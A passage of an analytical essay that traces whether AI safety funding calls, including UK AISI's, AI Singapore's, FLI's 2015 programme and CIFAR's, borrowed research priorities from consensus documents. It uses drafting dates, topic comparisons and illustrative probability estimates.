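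By contrast, there is little sign that the institute had anything to translate from the Consensus when it wrote the Alignment Project's call. The agenda is most detailed where the institute's own people had worked, and the institute's chief scientist had helped to invent debate seven years before the Consensus. The institute's priorities for its earlier Challenge Fund were also among the sources of the Consensus. Other calls could still translate from it.

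The usual reply to the translation argument is that a category broad enough to include any project does not constrain any of them. This seems mostly right. A court can strike down a regulation that conflicts with the law it is supposed to implement, but it is hard to think of a technical AI safety project that would conflict with the Consensus.

A broad category can affect what gets funded even if it rules nothing out, because a programme officer might fund a topic only after noticing it in the Consensus. But a project's fit with a broad category is hardly any evidence that this happened.

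### Which projects would the document have ruled out?

This suggests a practical test, which is to collect projects that researchers might plausibly propose and judge which ones the consensus document would have ruled out and which the call would have. The projects should come from sources other than those two texts, such as other funders' grants. The table applies the test to six examples. A proper test would use many more and have two people judge them separately.

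| Plausible project | Singapore Consensus | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| A tighter bound for prover-estimator debate | Allows it, under debate protocols | Allows it; the agenda lists the problem |
| An optimiser with more predictable results | Allows it, though it has no heading for it | Funded it |
| Watermarks for AI-generated images | Recommends it | Probably rules it out, because the risk doesn't come from misaligned AI |
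| A field test of how chatbots affect mental health | Recommends it | Probably rules it out, for the same reason |
| A comparison of national privacy laws | Rules it out as policy research | Probably rules it out |
| Making a model better at mathematics, with no safety aim | Rules it out, because it only adds capability | Rules it out |

The Consensus excludes only the last two, which almost any funder of technical safety research would also have rejected. Song and colleagues recommend the other work that the Alignment Project excludes. The project's narrower scope must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from the institute's focus on security and misaligned systems.

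Under this test, a good fit is only weak evidence of borrowing. Suppose the Consensus allows 95% of the projects that a technical safety funder might support without having read it. If a funded project fits, the likelihood ratio in favour of borrowing is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Multiplying that ratio across 60 funded projects would be double counting, even though it gives about 22, because a single decision to fund only technical work on misaligned AI would make nearly all of the projects fit at once. UK AISI had its own reasons for that decision.

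The most informative projects are those that both the consensus document and the call exclude but similar funders accept. The Singapore Consensus provides few of these because it seldom advises against a line of research. The closest it comes is probably its warning that debate might not work for superhuman systems. If UK AISI had dropped debate soon after reading that warning, it would have been some evidence of influence. Instead, the institute calls debate "among the most promising candidates" for overseeing highly advanced AI.

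## What do the drafting dates show, and can a call be the source of the consensus?

Shared topics rarely show which of two texts had them first, but dates sometimes do. A later text generally can't have shaped an earlier one, and the main exception is when people read a draft before publication. For two calls from the spring of 2025, the dates make the Singapore Consensus an unlikely source of one and show that the other was among the Consensus's own sources.

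### Which dates matter

| Date | What it establishes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the consensus document | When its drafters could first have passed its ideas to a funder | Version stamps, file names, drafters' emails |
| Consultation draft | When outside reviewers could first have done so | Invitations to comment |
| Publication | When anyone could read it | The publisher's page |
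| Announcement of the call | The latest time by which staff had settled the call's original areas | Press releases, procurement notices |
| Later edits to either text | Which version a reader is looking at | Archived copies, update logs |

Whether a call could have borrowed from a consensus document depends on when the funder's staff settled the call's areas and when they could first read some version of the document. Neither date is usually public, and the publication dates only set limits on them. A call published a week after a consensus document probably took little from the published text, since most funders need more than a week to write and approve a call. A call published a week before the document may still have drawn on a draft.

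### How to recover the dates

A funding call's public files often contain dates earlier than its announcement. AI Singapore, a national research programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, announced a call on 12 April 2023, but the guidelines, *AI Governance Pillar Research Grant Call 2023* (2023), have a version date of 8 March, five weeks earlier. The file's name includes "v9" and "230327", which probably means that staff saved a ninth version on 27 March. They seem to have kept editing for almost three weeks after the version date.

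The newest thing a text mentions also helps to date it. One focus area of the 2023 call covers ChatGPT in education. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so staff must have written that part no more than a few months before the call's announcement. The Consensus cites an Anthropic post from 24 April 2025, two days before the Singapore meeting, so its drafters were still adding references at that point. This method dates only the last revision, and the first draft may be much older.

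Procurement notices are useful because someone other than the funder hosts them. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's site for advertising contracts, has a notice for UK AISI's Challenge Fund published on 5 March 2025. That date matches the government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. But the site also has an almost identical notice published on 3 July. Anyone who found only the second notice would date the Fund to eight weeks after the Consensus and might conclude that UK AISI had time to borrow from it. Both notices were last edited on 27 October, so neither is good evidence of the original wording.

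Sometimes a call's wording shows that it was edited after launch. On the government's grants portal, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) gives 5 March as the launch date but says applicants "will now receive funding through monthly payments". The institute announced that change about three months after the launch, so the page can't be the original version.

Song and colleagues link to the copy of the Challenge Fund's priority areas that they used. The web address contains an identifier that appears to follow a common format, which begins with the creation time in seconds since 1970. If it does, someone uploaded the file on 6 March 2025, the day after the launch.

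Web archives keep dated copies of pages. One copy shows that the text existed by that date, and two copies that differ show that it changed between their dates.

### AI Singapore's 2025 joint call

AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offers up to S$1.2 million for projects that combine technical AI researchers with experts in the social sciences, humanities or arts. AI Singapore dates the announcement to 15 April 2025, 11 days before the Singapore meeting and 23 days before the Consensus came out. Two of the call's four themes are "Social Resilience" and "Control of Agents". The Consensus has a section called "Societal resilience research" in the part called "Control".

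Someone who ignored the dates could easily take this for borrowing, especially as both texts come from publicly funded bodies in Singapore. But the similarity is mostly in the labels:

| Theme of the call | What the call asks about | Nearest part of the Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in Life Opportunities | Defining fairness; detecting bias; the values of societies and organisations | No heading of its own |
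| Copyright Issues | Training data; AI-generated content; payment for creators | No heading of its own |
| Social Resilience | Disinformation and social divisions; dependence on AI; regulation | Protecting economic, biological and information security infrastructure; responding to AI incidents |
| Control of Agents | Alignment; communication; evaluation; who is responsible for an agent | Monitoring AI systems after their creation and intervening when needed |

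AI Singapore's call treats resilience mainly as a matter of whether communities hold together, while Song and colleagues focus more on whether infrastructure and institutions can withstand disruption and misuse. The call also includes regulation, whereas the Consensus leaves out policy research. The call places alignment and evaluation under the heading of controlling agents, but Song and colleagues define control more narrowly and put most evaluation under risk assessment.

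Much of the call more closely matches AI Singapore's own earlier work. In 2023 it asked researchers how to define fairness, how to counter disinformation, and whether relying on AI would cause workers to lose essential skills. All three questions appear again in 2025, the first under discrimination and the other two under social resilience. Disinformation was also the subject of AI Singapore's 2024 research call (AI Singapore, 2024) and one of four subjects in the call it announced in December 2022. Both times it named the subject "Discriminating Information", using "discriminating" to mean telling true information from false. A program that matched words might therefore link this subject to the 2025 theme of discrimination, which is about unfair treatment, instead of social resilience, which covers disinformation.

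Copyright and the control of agents have no obvious predecessor in those calls, so an outside source is more plausible for them. The Consensus can't be the source of the copyright theme if it doesn't cover copyright. The agents theme could have come from many other texts, such as the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had been public for eleven weeks.

The UK government also used the word "resilience" in May 2024, when it offered grants to improve "society's resilience" to AI risks (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*).

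### Could AI Singapore have used a draft?

The dates rule out the published Consensus as a source for the original call, but not the consultation draft, which the organisers sent to everyone due to attend. One AI Singapore staff member is among the contributors. If the draft arrived early enough, someone could have renamed a planned theme "Social Resilience" or added a theme on agents.

A consultation draft of the Consensus would have had to arrive quite early to influence AI Singapore's 2025 guidelines. If AI Singapore kept to its 2023 timetable, the guidelines had a version date of about 11 March and the last edits came around 30 March. The sources of the Consensus include a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, so a draft that already used this paper would have been too late for that timetable, though the drafters may have added the paper afterwards.

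AI Singapore could have borrowed from the draft only if it received the draft in time, the people writing the call saw it, and they changed a theme because of it. If these steps have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps happened, the chance that the call borrowed from the draft is only 3%. These figures are invented, and I think they are fairly generous.

The announcement page is weaker evidence because its date, 15 April, doesn't prove that the four themes were already on it that day. Nanyang Technological University's *GAIN Newsletter* (2025) has an independent copy of the list, but it dates from June, after the Consensus came out. A silent rewrite is unlikely, since AI Singapore logged changes to its earlier calls, including an updated link to the application portal, and the 2025 page has no note of a changed theme. An archived copy from before the Singapore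 meeting would show whether the themes were already there.

Going by the dates, the call could also have influenced the Consensus, since it was public while the drafters were still revising. But Song and colleagues don't list the call among their sources, and given how the two documents differ in content, there is little reason to suspect that it did.

The Consensus could still have affected the projects. Applications opened on 22 May and closed on 22 July, at least ten weeks after it was published, so applicants had time to read it. They might have used its section on monitoring to plan a proposal on agents, even though it did not influence the choice of that theme.

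### The Challenge Fund came before the Consensus

UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund nine weeks before Singapore published the Consensus, and the Consensus lists UK AISI's priority research areas among the frameworks it synthesises. The question for this call is therefore how much the Consensus took from the funder.

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the Fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* describes what each covers.

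| Area of the Fund | UKAuthority's description | Where the topic appears in the Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Protection against the misuse of AI | Split between development (robustness) and control (monitoring users and filtering outputs) |
| Control | Designing and evaluating control protocols | One of several topics within the much broader part called control |
| Alignment | Matching an AI's goals and actions to human intentions | Mostly under development, with scalable oversight under control |
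| Societal resilience | Building resilience into systems and infrastructure | A section with almost the same name, under control |

All four of the Fund's topics are in the Consensus, but its drafters didn't adopt the Fund's structure. They split safeguards in two and made resilience part of control. The Fund also has no separate area for risk assessment, which is a third of the Consensus.

Societal resilience is the best candidate for an idea that the Consensus took from the Fund, because both use it as a heading and the Fund used it first. The UK AI Security Institute had worked on the topic for some time, and its *Grants* page describes an earlier programme, first announced in Seoul, as intended to "increase societal resilience to AI-related risks". But the Consensus's section on resilience cites other work, including a 2024 paper on how societies could adapt to advanced AI, and doesn't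 cite the Fund. The Consensus's drafters probably read the Fund's list, but it is unclear whether the list affected what they wrote.

A consensus document may cite a source without borrowing from it, just as a funding call may. Song and colleagues may have included UK AISI's list because they drew ideas from it, or because their synthesis would have looked incomplete without a leading government institute.

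### The Fund's later revision

The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announces a "refreshed version" of the priority areas. The post came about three months after the fund's launch and advertises a webinar on 12 June, so it probably dates from early June 2025. The Consensus had been out for about a month by then, so UK AISI could have used it.

The staff gave a different reason, which was that the new version was "aligned more closely with the AISI Research Agenda", the institute's own plan. AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is organised mainly by type of risk, such as cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, while the Consensus is organised by the purpose of the research. The staff say they prioritise severe harms and threats to national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government-backed body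 is best placed to deliver. The last criterion would make little sense for a worldwide research agenda.

The staff's explanation isn't conclusive, because they also write that their programme has changed in response to "government and international priorities", which could include the Consensus. Still, the institute's priorities were already fairly clear before the Consensus came out on 8 May. Two days earlier, techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had described alignment and control as areas of focus for the institute. One could check the explanation by comparing the March and June versions of the Fund's list. A topic that was new in June and appeared in the Consensus but not in the institute's agenda would be some evidence of borrowing.

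The revised June list can't have been a source for the Consensus, which was published in May. A reader who compares the two today might find a match that wasn't there in March and wrongly count it as evidence that the Consensus borrowed from the call.

### What else went into the Consensus

The thirteen frameworks that Song and colleagues name alongside the International AI Safety Report are of four types.

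| Type of source | Frameworks named |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AISI's priority areas; guidelines on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency |
| AI companies | Anthropic's recommended research directions; Google DeepMind's approach to safety and security; OpenAI's account of its approach to safety and alignment |
| Research agendas and surveys | Anwar and others on language models; Bengio and others on extreme risks; Hendrycks and others on unsolved problems; Ji and others on alignment; Li and others on trustworthy AI; Reuel and others on technical governance |
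| Catalogues of risks | The AI Risk Repository from MIT; Weidinger and others on harms from language models |

Anthropic's influence is easier to trace than UK AISI's. Song and colleagues cite Anthropic's recommended directions for two specific topics: how models develop particular personas and behaviours, and how highly agentic systems might behave when people try to correct them or when they modify themselves.

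Companies could also comment on the draft. Euronews (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, one of the Consensus's planners, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and others "sent people to the Singapore conference". So a company could help review a draft that included its own priorities.

UK AISI also recommended Anthropic's list to Alignment Project applicants, so if a topic appears in the Consensus and receives funding from that project, the list may have contributed to both.

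### When three endorsements are really one

If the drafters of a consensus document take a topic from one funder's list, and a second funder then takes it from the document, three texts recommend the topic based on one independent judgement.

Suppose an expert body is three times as likely to list a topic that is worth funding as one that isn't. Starting from even odds, one listing raises the probability that the topic is worth funding to 75%. Three independent listings multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 96%. If the second and third texts only copied the first, the probability should stay at 75%.

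The mistake is easy to make because a consensus document rarely shows where each topic came from. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the Consensus as reflecting "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts from 11 countries". A funder whose list was one of the sources for the Consensus could quote that description in its next call. Readers would think a hundred experts had independently reached the funder's conclusion, when some of them may only have left the funder's topic in the draft.

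There is no sign that UK AISI cited the Consensus to justify the Alignment Project's agenda. Doing so would have been circular, because the Consensus was built partly from UK AISI's own priorities.

### How much does expert review add?

A defender of the Consensus could object that its contributors used their own judgment. Many of them know the field well, they came from competing companies and countries, and they could have objected to any topic in the draft. If a topic survived this review, that is some evidence in its favour, wherever it came from.

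This is correct, but how much the review adds depends on how many poor topics the reviewers would have removed. Suppose they would have removed 5% of the topics that were worth funding and 30% of those that weren't. Surviving the review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. For the topic that started on one funder's list, this raises the probability that it was worth funding from 75% to 80%. If the reviewers would have removed 80% of the poor topics instead, the ratio would be 4.75 and the probability would rise to 93%, nearly as high as with three independent listings.

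The first figure is probably closer for the Consensus. Song and colleagues write that they "attempted to be inclusive" of the topics researchers suggested. They had no budget to divide and didn't rank their topics, so a reviewer who thought a topic was only mildly useful had no strong reason to argue against it.

We may learn more from a later funder's choice, even if its staff took every topic from the Consensus. A funder that pays for five topics from a long list has to leave the others out. If the staff chose those five on the merits, their choice is new information about the topics, but not if they picked the ones that looked most familiar.

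Several kinds of evidence would show how much the review contributed:

- The consultation draft, with the comments on it, would show how many topics the reviewers removed, added or substantially changed. If they removed almost none, survival means little.
- Participants could have listed their own priorities before they saw the draft. A topic that many of them named without prompting would have much stronger support than one they merely accepted.
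- For each topic, the drafters could state which of the source frameworks contained it. If ten of them did, deleting one funder's list would hardly matter.

The last kind of evidence can be partly reconstructed from the published references. For AI control, Song and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Greenblatt and others that predates the Challenge Fund, so they would probably have included the topic without seeing the Fund's list. If so, the Fund and the Consensus are closer to two separate endorsements. But Song and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper on evaluating control measures that Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI co-wrote, so removing the Fund's list from their sources would not remove all of the institute's influence.

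## What does it show when the same people work on both?

Geoffrey Irving helped to invent AI debate, became UK AISI's chief scientist, and co-wrote a paper that the Singapore Consensus cites. People like Irving can carry ideas between a funder and a consensus document, but how strongly an overlap in personnel suggests borrowing depends first on what the person was able to change.

### Which roles give a person power over a text?

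| Role | Power over the text |
|---|---|
| Lead writer of a consensus document | Writes the headings and entries, and decides which comments to accept |
| Committee member | Varies: the Singapore Consensus's planning committee wrote the consultation draft, but some committees only lend their names |
| Conference participant | Can comment on a draft, though the writers can ignore the comment |
| Drafter of a call | Chooses the research areas and exclusions, if managers approve |
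| Adviser to a funder | Can suggest areas, though the staff can ignore the suggestion |
| Reviewer of proposals | None over the call, but some over which projects win |
| Grantee | None over the call, but decides what to propose |

Overlap is most informative when the same person was a lead writer of the consensus document and helped draft the funding call. Someone who attended the conference and later won a grant had little influence over the document and none over the call. Either person could be described as having "worked on both", so the phrase means little unless we know their roles.

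### Why overlap supports two explanations at once

When the same people work on a consensus document and a funding call, a match between the two could come from borrowing or from views those people already held. A programme officer involved in both might read a consultation draft, like one of its headings and add it to the next call. But if the officer had believed in that topic for years, proposed it for the document and also put it in the call, the texts would match just as well, and the call would have included the topic without the document.

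The earlier example gave borrowing a prior probability of 25%, independent choice 50% and a common source 25%. Suppose a shared adviser appears in 80% of cases of borrowing, 30% of cases of independent choice and 70% of cases with a common source. Finding one then raises the probability of borrowing to 38% and of a common source to 33%, and lowers that of independent choice to 29%. These figures are invented, but overlap will usually count mainly against independent choice.

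An adviser's earlier work can help show whether an idea in a funding call came from the adviser or from the consensus document. If the adviser had published the idea before anyone drafted the document, the adviser probably brought it to both texts. If the adviser had never mentioned it before the conference and promoted it afterwards, it more likely came from the document or the discussions around it.

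### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose 500 experts are eligible to advise on AI safety research, and 100 of them contributed to a consensus document. A funder picks 20 advisers at random from the 500. The expected overlap is:

20 × 100/500 = 4

By chance alone, at least one of the funder's 20 advisers would have contributed to the document about 99% of the time, so finding one who did is almost worthless as evidence. An overlap of eight or more would be more interesting, since chance would produce it only about 3% of the time.

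But funders and conference organisers both prefer well-known researchers rather than choosing at random. Suppose that 100 of the 500 experts are prominent, and that 60 of them contributed to the document, along with 40 of the other 400. If the funder picks 15 advisers from the prominent group and 5 from the rest, the expected overlap is 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1, or 9.5. An overlap of eight would then be slightly lower than we'd expect if nobody involved in the document had any influence on the funder.

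The expected overlap also depends on who counts as eligible. If only 200 people have the right expertise, random choice alone would give an overlap of 10. AI safety has been a small field for most of its history, so a long list of shared names may show only that the organisers and the funder both needed experts.

### Funder staff in the Singapore Consensus

Four funders discussed so far had staff among the contributors whom Song and colleagues list.

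| Funder | Contributors | Calls before the meeting of 26 April 2025 | Calls after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Freya Hempleman, Tammy Masterson, Martin Soto | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
| Schmidt Sciences | Michael Belinsky | Inference-time compute | Trustworthy AI; multi-agent safety |
| ARIA | David Dalrymple | None discussed here | Multi-agent safety, with partners |
| AI Singapore | William Tjhi | Joint call on research and governance | None discussed here |

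None of these six people sat on the planning committee or coordinated the writing, but they could comment on the draft, like the other participants. The list gives their employers but not their jobs, and it doesn't show who drafted any call. Belinsky, for example, may have written much of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda or none of it.

For the calls that came before the meeting, staff could more plausibly have carried ideas from the funder into the Consensus than the other way round. For the later calls, ideas could have moved in either direction, but the comparison of Schmidt Sciences' agenda with the Consensus found few distinctive matches.

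Searching such a list by employer can also miss important people. Irving isn't on it, although the Consensus draws on his work. Max Tegmark is listed three times, as a committee member, a writing coordinator and an individual contributor, but only under MIT. In 2015 Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and he helped write both an expert statement of research priorities and the history of one of the first funding calls in AI safety.

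### The Future of Life Institute's three weeks in 2015

FLI held a conference, published a statement of priorities and opened a call for proposals within three weeks.

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–5 January | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico |
| 11 January | FLI announces an open letter, with a research priorities document attached |
| 15 January | Elon Musk's $10 million donation to FLI becomes public |
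| 22 January | FLI opens applications for grants |
| 23 January | The drafters update the priorities document |
| 1 March | Initial proposals are due |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the meeting's aim as identifying promising research directions. AI researchers met experts in economics, law and ethics, with no journalists present. The scientific organising committee had 11 members, including Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk spoke at the meeting.

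Six days after the meeting ended, leading researchers had signed a letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial, Galef reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), refers readers to the attached document for "many examples" of such research. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, was one of the signatories.

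A footnote in the January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) separates the contributors' roles unusually clearly. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted the document. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, who had both helped to organise the conference, gave "major input", and the footnote names 17 people who gave feedback.

CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that supported the conference, wrote that the meeting "resulted in" the priorities paper. The drafters had probably started before the meeting. Their bibliography gives an access date of 27 November 2014 for one website, five weeks before the conference, although they could have copied that entry from an older file. As with the Singapore Consensus, the short gap between the meeting and publication suggests that participants mostly commented on an existing text.

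The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), says that over 8,000 people signed the letter "in support of the research priorities outlined here". This is somewhat stronger than the letter itself, in which the signatories recommended more research on robust and beneficial AI and agreed that concrete directions existed. Someone could sign it while thinking that half of the examples in the attachment were not worth pursuing.

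The dates on FLI's website could mislead anyone reconstructing this sequence. The site dates the conference page to 12 October 2015, the letter to 28 October and the call to 6 December, nine months after initial proposals were due. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) gives the call's opening date as 22 January.

### What FLI's call took from the document

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was open about the connection. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) begins with the open letter, states that the call's aim is "to support such research", and refers applicants to the priorities document for suitable topics. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, FLI staff describe the programme as aimed at the letter's goals and "the sort of research" in the priorities document.

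The citation therefore supplied research areas, which is one of the more substantial uses of a citation. Applicants didn't have to keep to those areas, because FLI would consider any project that made AI more robust or beneficial, even on a topic that neither text named.

| Subject | Priorities document | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Defines verification, validity, security and control | Repeats the four definitions almost word for word |
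| Law and ethics | Liability, machine ethics, weapons, privacy, professional ethics | Includes all but professional ethics |
| Economics | Job forecasts, other market disruptions, policy, economic measures | Includes job forecasts and policy |
| Judging AI policies | Lists six possible criteria | Repeats the list, with an apparent slip |
| Education and outreach | No section | Courses and events, with about 15% of the money |
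| Time horizon | Covers short-term and long-term work | Gives priority to work that would matter for far more capable AI |

The slip is in the last criterion for judging a policy, which in the document is its ability to adapt to "changing circumstances". In the call, the sentence continues "to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", which is the definition of security from elsewhere in both texts. Somebody seems to have pasted it in the wrong place. Neither version of the document contains the error, so the call was probably assembled from the document's text, not the other way round.

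By the tests used for other calls, this would be excellent evidence of borrowing, because the wording matches, the document came first, and the funder acknowledges it. But FLI's staff also made choices that the document doesn't explain. They added education, favoured long-term problems, and expected to spend roughly half of the money on computer science and a fifth on policy.

### Who received the grants?

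According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won, sharing about $7 million. Six of the 37 project leaders had helped to draft the priorities document or given feedback on it: Russell, Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman. Thirteen, including all six of these, appear in the conference photograph. (Anyone matching such lists by computer should check for variants, since Roff is "Roff-Perkins" in the caption and Dietterich is "Tom".)

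In two cases we can follow a researcher's own work through the whole process:

- Roff had written about human control over autonomous weapons. The drafters cited that work when they asked how to define "meaningful human control", and Roff gave feedback on their text. FLI's call asked whether some systems must remain under such control, and Roff won a grant to study it.
- Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what someone wants from how they behave. The priorities document suggests this approach and cites Russell's papers. Russell's grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, was for an extension of it.

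The document and the grant match in both cases, but this doesn't show that the document changed the researcher's plans. Roff and Russell would probably have wanted to do similar work anyway, though perhaps without FLI's money.

The available figures can't establish whether the overlap reflects favouritism. About one applicant in eight won a grant, so if 30 people from the conference had applied, we would expect about four winners, far fewer than the actual 13. But nobody has published how many of them applied, and FLI had invited people partly because they were leading researchers, who would be expected to write stronger proposals.

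The selection process doesn't settle the matter either, because outsiders can't check whether any contributors to the document reviewed proposals. FLI used outside experts as reviewers and, following standard practice, kept their identities secret. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the fund, thought the review panel had chosen on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. Its staff had read applications and attended the panel's meeting, so they were well informed but hardly independent. One of them, Howie Lempel, had also attended the Puerto Rico conference.

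### Grantees who cited the document back

Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, began a project abstract by saying that FLI's priorities document "calls for research" on advanced systems that behave beneficially. One of the project's aims was to improve models of "corrigible" agents, which don't resist their programmers' attempts to correct them. The document does recommend work on corrigibility, citing a paper by Fallenstein and colleagues for the idea. Fallenstein could therefore justify more MIRI research with a recommendation that MIRI's earlier work had helped to support.

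This isn't improper, since applicants have to explain how a project fits a call, and FLI had told them to read the document. But counting the abstract as a separate endorsement of the document, or the document as a separate endorsement of MIRI's work, would mean counting some of the same people's views twice.

Fallenstein's appears to be the only published abstract that names the document. Others echo FLI's language. Peter Asaro, for example, wrote about systems that "supersede current capabilities", a phrase that is in the call's funding criteria but not in the document. Applicants had good reason to study the call's wording, since reviewers would judge them by its criteria.

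FLI's staff knew that applicants might cite its priorities for show. They warned against "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme as if it fitted the call, and said they wouldn't fund such proposals. These proposals are as hard to detect as calls that cite a consensus document only for legitimacy. For example, FLI funded Michael Wooldridge's proposal to develop a code of ethics for AI research and Michael Wellman's to study the risks of automated trading. Both topics resemble ones that are in the priorities document but missing from the call's short list. The document may have given Wooldridge and Wellman the idea, or they may have been working on these subjects already.

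### The same people ten years later

Russell and Tegmark were on the committee that planned the Singapore Consensus. Mallah was a contributor, as was Jacob Steinhardt, who had led one of the 37 projects. The wording overlaps too. In 2015 the drafters explained verification with the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity with "Did I build the right system?" Song and colleagues use the same two questions in their glossary to explain verification and validation.

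Shared authors and shared wording don't prove that the Consensus borrowed from the 2015 document. Song and colleagues describe these terms as central concepts in systems engineering, so the writers could have taken the questions from many engineering texts. Russell or Tegmark may have suggested them both times, but they would then be a common source, bringing a familiar idea to both documents.

### Is "borrowing" the right word for what FLI did?

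Tegmark was FLI's president, helped to organise the conference, co-wrote the priorities document and was the contact for questions about the letter. When FLI's staff copied the document into the call, they were largely reusing their own institute's work. This is like a researcher pasting a paragraph from an old paper into a grant application, which would not normally be called borrowing.

The document shaped the call under the counterfactual definition, since the call would certainly have had different wording without it. But it did so much as a first draft shapes a second, because FLI's leaders would still have held most of the same views and would presumably have written another list.

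The case that FLI borrowed is stronger for ideas that came from outsiders. Russell worked at Berkeley and Dewey at Oxford, and most of the people who gave feedback came from universities and companies. If Roff persuaded the drafters to add a question about weapons, and FLI then copied it into the call, an outside expert changed what FLI asked for. The finished document doesn't record who suggested what, but a draft from before the conference, with comments, would show how often this happened.

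The letter may also have affected whether there was a call at all. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." FLI likewise credits the donation to the researchers' agreement. Musk and FLI both had reason to say this, since it made the programme look like a response to the field rather than to one donor's worries. Musk was also already an adviser to CSER, had spoken at the conference and had signed the letter himself, so he may well have given the money without the letter. But if Musk's explanation is true, the consensus had a large effect that comparing research areas could not reveal.

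Readers needed to know about the relationship, whatever we call it. The call's opening paragraph accurately attributes the letter to "a large international group of leading AI researchers", but doesn't mention that FLI organised it, though the answers for applicants disclose that FLI's founders and many of its advisers had signed. An applicant who read only the overview could think FLI was responding to an outside consensus, when it had convened the experts and helped write their priorities.

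"Implementing" is probably a better word than "borrowing" when one organisation does all of this. It doesn't imply that the funder changed its mind, and it leaves open how much the outside experts contributed. Other cases are less clear-cut. UK AISI hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and runs funding calls, but most of the report's writers are from outside the institute. Bengio chairs the report and has roles in Canada's AI safety research, where funders cite it. Here "borrowing" can still be the right word for research areas that came from people outside the funder.

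## Did the International AI Safety Report set Canada's AI safety research priorities?

In November 2024, before opening any calls on AI safety, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) announced that a consensus document, the International AI Safety Report, would guide its research on the subject. CIFAR runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Funders rarely make such commitments in advance, and this one lets us compare what CIFAR said it would do with what it did.

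### Two statements on one day

The Canadian government launched the institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, including C$27 million for CIFAR. That day, in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, Brooks (2024) wrote on CIFAR's website that the International AI Safety Report would be the programme's "initial roadmap for setting priority areas". In its more cautious press release, CIFAR (2024) promised to support the priorities the institute identified, "while considering key international reports" such as this one.

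These statements are compatible, but they differ on how much the report influenced the priorities. If the report were a roadmap, staff would derive the priorities from it, whereas according to the press release, the institute picks the priorities and CIFAR's staff keep the report in mind.

The press release fits the formal arrangements better. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), an office in the federal innovation department oversees the research agenda. That announcement quotes Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, but doesn't mention the report. The public record of CIFAR's funding agreement, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, lists expected results such as new knowledge and trained researchers but doesn't mention the report either.

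Both of CIFAR's texts also list areas in which Canadian researchers were already working. Both include privacy and the safe use of AI in high-risk applications. Brooks added the detection of AI-generated disinformation, while the press release lists AI-generated content in general and the evaluation of advanced models. CIFAR wanted the programme to further this work, so it already had some priorities before it needed a roadmap.

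CIFAR had good reason to name the report whether or not its staff planned to use it, because Bengio holds a CIFAR chair and co-directs one of its research programmes. Brooks mentions both roles in the same sentence as the roadmap. Suppose a funder that will borrow from the document is twice as likely as one that won't to announce a roadmap, but half as likely to weaken that promise in a press release the same day. The two pieces of evidence then cancel out, and the probability of borrowing stays at 25%, the starting point in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but anyone who quotes only the roadmap sentence leaves out the press release, which is evidence against borrowing.

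The dates allow for borrowing. Only the interim version of the report existed in November 2024, but it had been public for six months. The institute's priorities were also still open. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister dated 25 November, said the institute would consult widely "as it develops its research priorities". The note also named risk assessment, evaluation frameworks and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video), so officials already had some firm ideas.

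### The first call opened a day after the report came out

On 12 December 2024 CIFAR appointed Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, as co-directors. On 30 January 2025 they opened their first call, for one-year "Catalyst" projects of up to C$100,000 each. Bengio's team had published the first full edition of the report the day before.

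The subheading of *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the institute's focus on trustworthy AI as a response to the International AI Safety Report. Papernot also told Hemmadi that the programme would try to answer some of the report's questions. But the call opened the next day, so the report could have shaped the call's topics only through the interim version or an advance copy.

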